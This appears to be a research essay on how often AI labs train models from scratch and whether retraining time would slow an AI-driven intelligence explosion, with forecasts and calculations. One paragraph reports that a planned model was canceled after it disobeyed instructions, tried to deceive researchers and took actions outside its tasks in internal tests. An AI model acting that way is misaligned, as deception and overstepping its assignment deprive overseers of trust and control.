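| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | 1 | $1.05 | $2/$10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 5 | $0.72 | $2/$10 |

GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. It scored within a point of Astra at 22 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). It also scored higher than GPT-6 Sol, including by 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

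OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the model "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol" and has sections on coding, professional work, computer use, science, factuality, safety and price, but none on training. This leaves several explanations open. OpenAI could have continued reinforcement learning on GPT-6 Sol, or used Astra as a teacher, which would explain how a cheap model nearly matches an expensive one. It could also have trained the two Sols in parallel and released the weaker one because it was ready first.

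Results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, count against the idea that a few days of extra tuning produced the whole gain. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy was eight points higher than GPT-6 Sol's, and it gave false answers to a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Li's work on open models suggests that rare facts are among the hardest things to add to a model of a given size, so the gain may come from further training on a lot of text or from a different base model. But GPT-6.1 Sol also uses 10 to 30 percent more tokens per task, and longer reasoning can help a model recall facts it learned in training.

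The seven days between the two announcements are little evidence of how long the training took, and they don't rule out a run from scratch. The hypothetical run used earlier, with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would take 90 days on 3,900 H100 chips. At the same efficiency, 100,000 equally fast chips would finish it in three and a half days. OpenAI has not published the size of the Sol models, so outsiders can't tell whether they are small enough to have been trained from scratch in seven days.

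A count of releases also omits models that a company trains but does not release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch a stronger Astra in October but canceled it because the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI therefore had a substantially improved version ready to test within four weeks of releasing the original. Continuing to train the original would have been the quickest way to make that version, but Gangwar does not report whether OpenAI did so.

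After GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Astra's price per token fell by only 20 percent, while Sol's stayed the same (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), so most of Astra's saving must come from using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also emphasizes shorter outputs, which post-training can produce without changing the base model.

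Early testers complained that these models fell into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI made those improvements to models it had already given to testers, so they are the one part of the series that almost certainly didn't require training from scratch.

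### Known and inferred fresh runs

The best-established gap between training runs from scratch is DeepSeek's, at 16 months. OpenAI's gaps look shorter, but they are inferred. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and the base models of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra may have been only a few months apart. A company with enough chips can overlap its runs, so the gap between new base models can be shorter than the time it takes to train one.

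| Model from the fresh run | Released | How firmly established | Later releases from the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Inferred by SemiAnalysis | Possibly OpenAI's main models until late 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Stated by DeepSeek | R1, V3.1, V3.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Very likely, from its scale | None known |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Stated by Moonshot | K2 Thinking, K2.5, Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 |
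| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google states that it modifies no earlier model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Stated by DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, judging by its name |
| Claude base with data to about December 2025 | First used in Opus 4.7 | Inferred by Shankar from a quiz | Later Claude models up to Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Newer data inferred by Shankar; could be a continuation | Unknown |
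| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Likely, from OpenAI's wording, the price and the size of the cluster | Possibly GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |

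## How much faster can AI improve AI if it does not have to retrain from scratch?

A training run of several months delays every improvement that needs a new base model. This delay is tolerable while researchers also need months to find the next improvement, but it may matter much more if AI systems take over the research and work faster. Suppose the research for four generations of models takes 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, because each generation speeds up work on the next. If every generation also needs a three-month training run, the totals are 11, 7, 5 and 4 months, and no later generation can take less than three months. If the runs also halve in length with each generation, the totals are 11, 5.5, 2.8 and 1.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating.

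A software intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI software, without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that one could begin once AI fully automates AI research. The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. According to *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, some people use it for any process in which better models lead to further improvements. Others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth without human help.

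According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two earlier forecasting models multiplied software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", which they used to determine what AI could do. Under that calculation alone, a better algorithm improves AI as soon as someone discovers it.

### Spending one doubling on shorter runs

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought uses two calculations to estimate what would change without the time spent retraining from scratch. He presents both as rough and tentative.

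In the first, researchers (human or AI) alternate between improving the software and training a new model with it. Software doubles when it uses compute twice as efficiently. Davidson estimates that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

The whole cycle goes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. After one further doubling of training efficiency, a developer can halve the training time by using the same cluster to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The cycle therefore needs six doublings to double its speed, five for the research and one for the training.

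A short calculation shows how much the sixth doubling matters. Let S be the level of software, starting at 1. Let T be the time one doubling would take at the starting pace, and N the number of doublings after which the pace itself has doubled. Then

growth rate of S = (ln 2 / T) × S^(1/N)

and software would become infinite after a time of

N × T / ln 2

Real software would reach some limit first, so the result is useful only for comparing scenarios. Retraining slows an extreme explosion much more than a moderate one. Raising N from 5 to 6 lengthens the process by 20 percent, which is also Davidson's figure. But if one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise N from 1 to 2, and the process would take twice as long.

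Davidson assumes for simplicity that research stops during training. Developers actually keep doing research during a run, so in this respect the calculation overstates the delay.

### A longer delay in the spreadsheet

The second calculation gives a much larger delay. It begins just after a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP has produced an AI that can do all AI research. Software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The developer can now use the training cluster in two ways:

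- Without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and every discovery improves the AI at once.
- With retraining, half the compute goes to research, and the other half keeps training the AI with the latest algorithms.

The table shows how many months pass before software would become infinite.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day run | With retraining, after a 30-day run |
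|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long when the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long when it took 30. The last row also assumes a faster start, so fewer doublings are not the only reason its times are short.

With retraining, the AI improves slowly at first because most of its training used the old algorithms. Half the cluster adds 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day, or 3 × 10²⁸ in 60 days. Over those 60 days the algorithms become four times as efficient, so the new training is worth roughly 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the original efficiency. That brings the total only from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200, a thirteenfold increase. (A sentence in Davidson's text puts the 200-day increase at a hundredfold, which doesn't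 match the table beside it.)

Davidson attributes the gap between the two calculations to how suddenly automation arrives. The first assumes that training runs get shorter as AI gradually takes over the research, so they are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. The second, in the spreadsheet, combines that fast progress with a training run of the old length. Retraining seriously delays progress if AI research is automated all at once, whereas gradual automation gives developers time to adapt.

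How the spreadsheet divides compute explains much of the rest. Halving the compute for research makes research half as fast throughout, which by itself doubles the time needed to reach any given result. In the row for three doublings, this turns 5 months into 10. The spreadsheet also gives 10 months after a 30-day run, so the division of compute accounts for nearly the whole delay. After a 100-day run it gives 16 months, and the extra six months come from the large amount of old training.

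Half of the chips is also a large share to give to training. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer that gave training a smaller share would have more chips left for experiments, so it would lose less research speed than the one in the spreadsheet, but its AI would also improve more slowly.

### What fresh runs would add

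Even when the AI retrains in the spreadsheet, it does not go back to random weights, and all its earlier training still counts. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version in which each new model has to start from scratch, but reports no results from it.

Davidson's numbers give a rough idea of how much such a rule would delay a developer. If the developer starts a fresh run on day 60, using half the cluster and algorithms four times as efficient as the original ones, the run adds the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day. It needs 80 days to reach 1.6 × 10²⁹, the existing model's level on day 60. If the existing model's training had continued, it would be well past 2.5 × 10²⁹ by then.

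Under these assumptions a fresh run can never catch up, because both models gain equally from each new day of training and the existing one has a head start. Starting again makes sense only if the existing model can't benefit fully from the new methods. This could happen if a new design doesn't fit the old weights, or if long earlier training reduces the benefit of further training, as Liew and Kato's saturation law predicts. The spreadsheet includes neither problem, so it probably understates the delay for improvements that need a fresh run.

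### Where distillation and mid-training fit

The case without retraining is also unrealistic for most improvements. Davidson thinks it fits better prompts, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. Developers can use a new prompt the day they write it. Distillation comes fairly close, since it can take only a few hours, but it spreads an improvement to more models without improving the best one.

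Mid-training and conversion fall between the two cases. They take days or weeks and leave the earlier training in place. Updates such as Kimi K2.5's, which used about as many tokens as the original pretraining, are at the slow end.

The effect on a whole development cycle depends on how fast the research has become. Suppose a generation of models now takes 12 months of research followed by three months of training from scratch. The table compares this with replacing the training run with the six-day update from the earlier worked example.

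| Speed of research | Cycle with a three-month run | Cycle with a six-day update |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 months | 12.2 months |
| 10 times as fast | 4.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 100 times as fast | 3.1 months | 10 days |

Avoiding retraining from scratch becomes more useful as AI can do more of the research. At today's research speed, it shortens the cycle by less than a fifth. If research becomes ten times as fast, a developer that still has to retrain from scratch progresses 3.6 times as fast as before, while one that can avoid it progresses nearly 11 times as fast.

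These figures leave out post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3 and is needed after a six-day update as well as after a fresh run. Including it would lengthen the shortest cycle in the table from 10 days to 19. Once a developer skips the fresh run, post-training and safety tests make up most of the remaining delay. The table's most doubtful assumption is that the update delivers every improvement the researchers have found.

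### What share of progress can skip the fresh run?

Whether shortcuts could sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software supplies more AI research labor than the next improvement requires, and slows if r is below 1. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

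The five doublings in the earlier calculation also come from r, through the formula

N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

where p measures how much additional labor speeds up research. With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, N is 5.6, which they treat as roughly five. The value of 2.5 is close to their median for cases in which progress accelerates at all. With the overall median of 1.2, N would be 20, and adding one doubling for retraining would hardly matter.

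Suppose developers can add only a share s of the gains to an existing model, and the rest must wait for a fresh run. The AI systems doing the research then improve by only s × r doublings each time research effort doubles, so progress between fresh runs accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. This requires s to be more than 40 percent if r = 2.5, and more than 83 percent if r = 1.2. The threshold follows from the equations that Davidson and Houlden use, but they don't calculate it.

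Their paper does imply a rough value for one part of s. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, not counting improvements made after training, and shorten the doubling time to six months to include those improvements. If the estimate is right, between a quarter and a third of the progress comes after pretraining, which is below both thresholds.

That share is a judgment-based adjustment, and there are reasons to expect the true value of s to be higher. Mid-training and conversion can add some data and design improvements that would normally go into pretraining. Researchers would also concentrate on changes they could use immediately. And new post-training methods can bring much larger gains than a steady trend would suggest, as in Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. But the gains from post-training a given base model may be limited.

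On these numbers, shortcuts alone would probably not sustain accelerating progress unless diminishing returns are mild and developers can also add close to half of all improvements late. Progress could still be much faster than it is now. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation of AI research to initially speed up software progress about eightfold, so even if progress then slowed, AI could improve a lot before the next training run from scratch.

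### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Davidson and Houlden also simulated an explosion with retraining. They used the rule from the first calculation, in which N becomes N + 1 and training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles.

| Progress made | Period | Chance without retraining | Chance with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
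| At least 10 years' worth | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years' worth | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

A year's worth of progress means one year of total AI progress at recent rates, from both better software and more compute. Retraining doesn't lower any of these chances, partly because it softens slowdowns as well as accelerations. When progress slows, developers can let their training runs get longer again and use more of their efficiency gains to make better models.

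However, this is weak evidence that waiting for training runs is harmless, because the simulation puts no lower limit on their length. It assumes that developers can always trade efficiency for speed, which is the main point in dispute.

Training runs have been getting longer, but the economic reasoning behind Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run suggests that faster research would make them shorter. If software doubles every month, as at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet, and chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the best length is about 42 days, much closer to the 30-day case than to the 100-day one.

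Physical limits could stop runs from getting much shorter than that. A model's weights are updated one batch at a time, and each update has to wait for the one before. In a made-up example, a run of 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million tokens takes 250,000 updates. If each update takes at least a second, the run lasts at least 2.9 days, however many chips the developer has. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns from each update.

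Long before that limit, chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) model this time in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*. It depends on both the amount of data that chips must move and the delay before it arrives. How much this slows retraining depends on the kind of algorithmic improvement. An algorithm that needs half as many tokens also needs half as many updates, so the run gets shorter without chips exchanging more data per second. An algorithm that achieves the same result with a smaller model needs just as many updates, so the run gets shorter only if the chips complete each one faster. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if training doesn't parallelize well enough.

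### Research compute and improvements that need scale

Even if training took no time, experiments would still need chips. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and assume that additional labor can partly make up for the lack of additional compute. They start with AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but with an exponent of p = 0.3, it speeds up progress only by a factor of 900^0.3, or 7.7. If labor can't replace experiments even to this extent, the number of experiments limits progress, and faster retraining helps mainly by freeing chips for more of them.

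Improvements that work only at large scale could be a bigger obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r. A value of 2.5 would become 1.25, which still allows a slow acceleration. The median of 1.2 would become 0.6, and progress would slow down over time. Forethought concludes that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. Shortcuts would not solve the problem, because training compute would be scarce whether a developer used it for a fresh run or a long update.

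### Training data better than any human could write

A second objection is that AI can't improve further by copying human experts once it is better than all of them. According to Forethought, developers have improved their data largely by extracting knowledge that already existed, for example by filtering web pages or paying experts to write demonstrations. AI that has surpassed the experts would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, or invent tasks harder than any existing ones that still have checkable answers.

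An AI system might also become worse at research after discovering a better method, because it will have learned the new method less well than the old one. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs as well as the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough because current models need to see an idea in many forms to learn it well.

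Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. Dealing with it would mean writing a large and varied body of text about each new method and training the next model on it, much as EntiGraph and Lin et al. did with existing documents. Continued pretraining is the natural way to do this without training from scratch, but it saves little time when there is a lot to teach. A developer could also avoid much of the tax by finding training methods that need fewer examples.

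Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50 percent longer, steps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 months become 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and each is still half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument depends on the slowdown staying proportional to the length of each step. A fixed delay, such as a minimum length for training runs or safety tests, matters more as the other steps get shorter.

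### The case for friction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that any of this leads to an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He gives three reasons:

- AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss. Training a leading model means balancing many goals at once, and a better number often doesn't make a model more useful.
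- Thousands of agents based on similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and the best few researchers can direct only so many of them.
- People will continue to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

For the second reason, Lambert refers to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

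1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can be divided among workers (f = 0.9), ten workers make it 5.3 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast. A training run from scratch acts like the part that can't be divided, so its share of the cycle grows as the rest of the research speeds up.

Lambert's first reason applies strongly to shortcuts. He argues that most of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last few percent of performance and in not damaging the model's other abilities. The experiments on forgetting support him, since many late changes improved one skill but weakened another. A developer that adds many quick updates faces this tradeoff with each one. In an earlier Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert predicted that developers would manage to train models continually while people use them. He saw control as the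 main difficulty, because a constantly changing model leaves no time for the usual safety training.

That post was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. One reader, who thinks an explosion is likely, replied that Lambert had argued against a weaker claim than the scenario makes. In the scenario, the largest speed-ups come only after AI surpasses people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy work with data. If that happens, the first reason no longer holds, but the limits on chips, training time and human approval would remain.

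### Forecasts that include training time

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now treats training as a delay in its forecasts. In August, it changed its forecasting model so that software improvements take effect only through training, and the model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group acknowledges in a footnote that, until recently, it had not counted the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms.

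The change made very fast takeoffs less likely and the typical takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other steps that can't run in parallel. He therefore assumes a 25 percent chance that something will make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

Three months later, new evidence moved the forecasts much further in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect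 by November.

All the forecasters behind the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods keeps the existing model but uses only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gives a median date of February 2027. Using only futures that also match a smaller acceleration in May gives later dates. Most of the other methods extend recent trends, so they reflect training delays only as far as those delays have already affected the trends. In a newer toy model by Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software explosion occurs.

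The estimated acceleration is evidence that AI can still speed up progress despite current training times. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Lambert, because he also expected a huge step forward in 2026 and doubted only that the acceleration would continue. It also doesn't show how much of the progress required training models from scratch. If Shankar's inference from his quiz is right, Anthropic built several of its 2026 models on the same base model, so at least part of its progress came from changing a model it had already trained.
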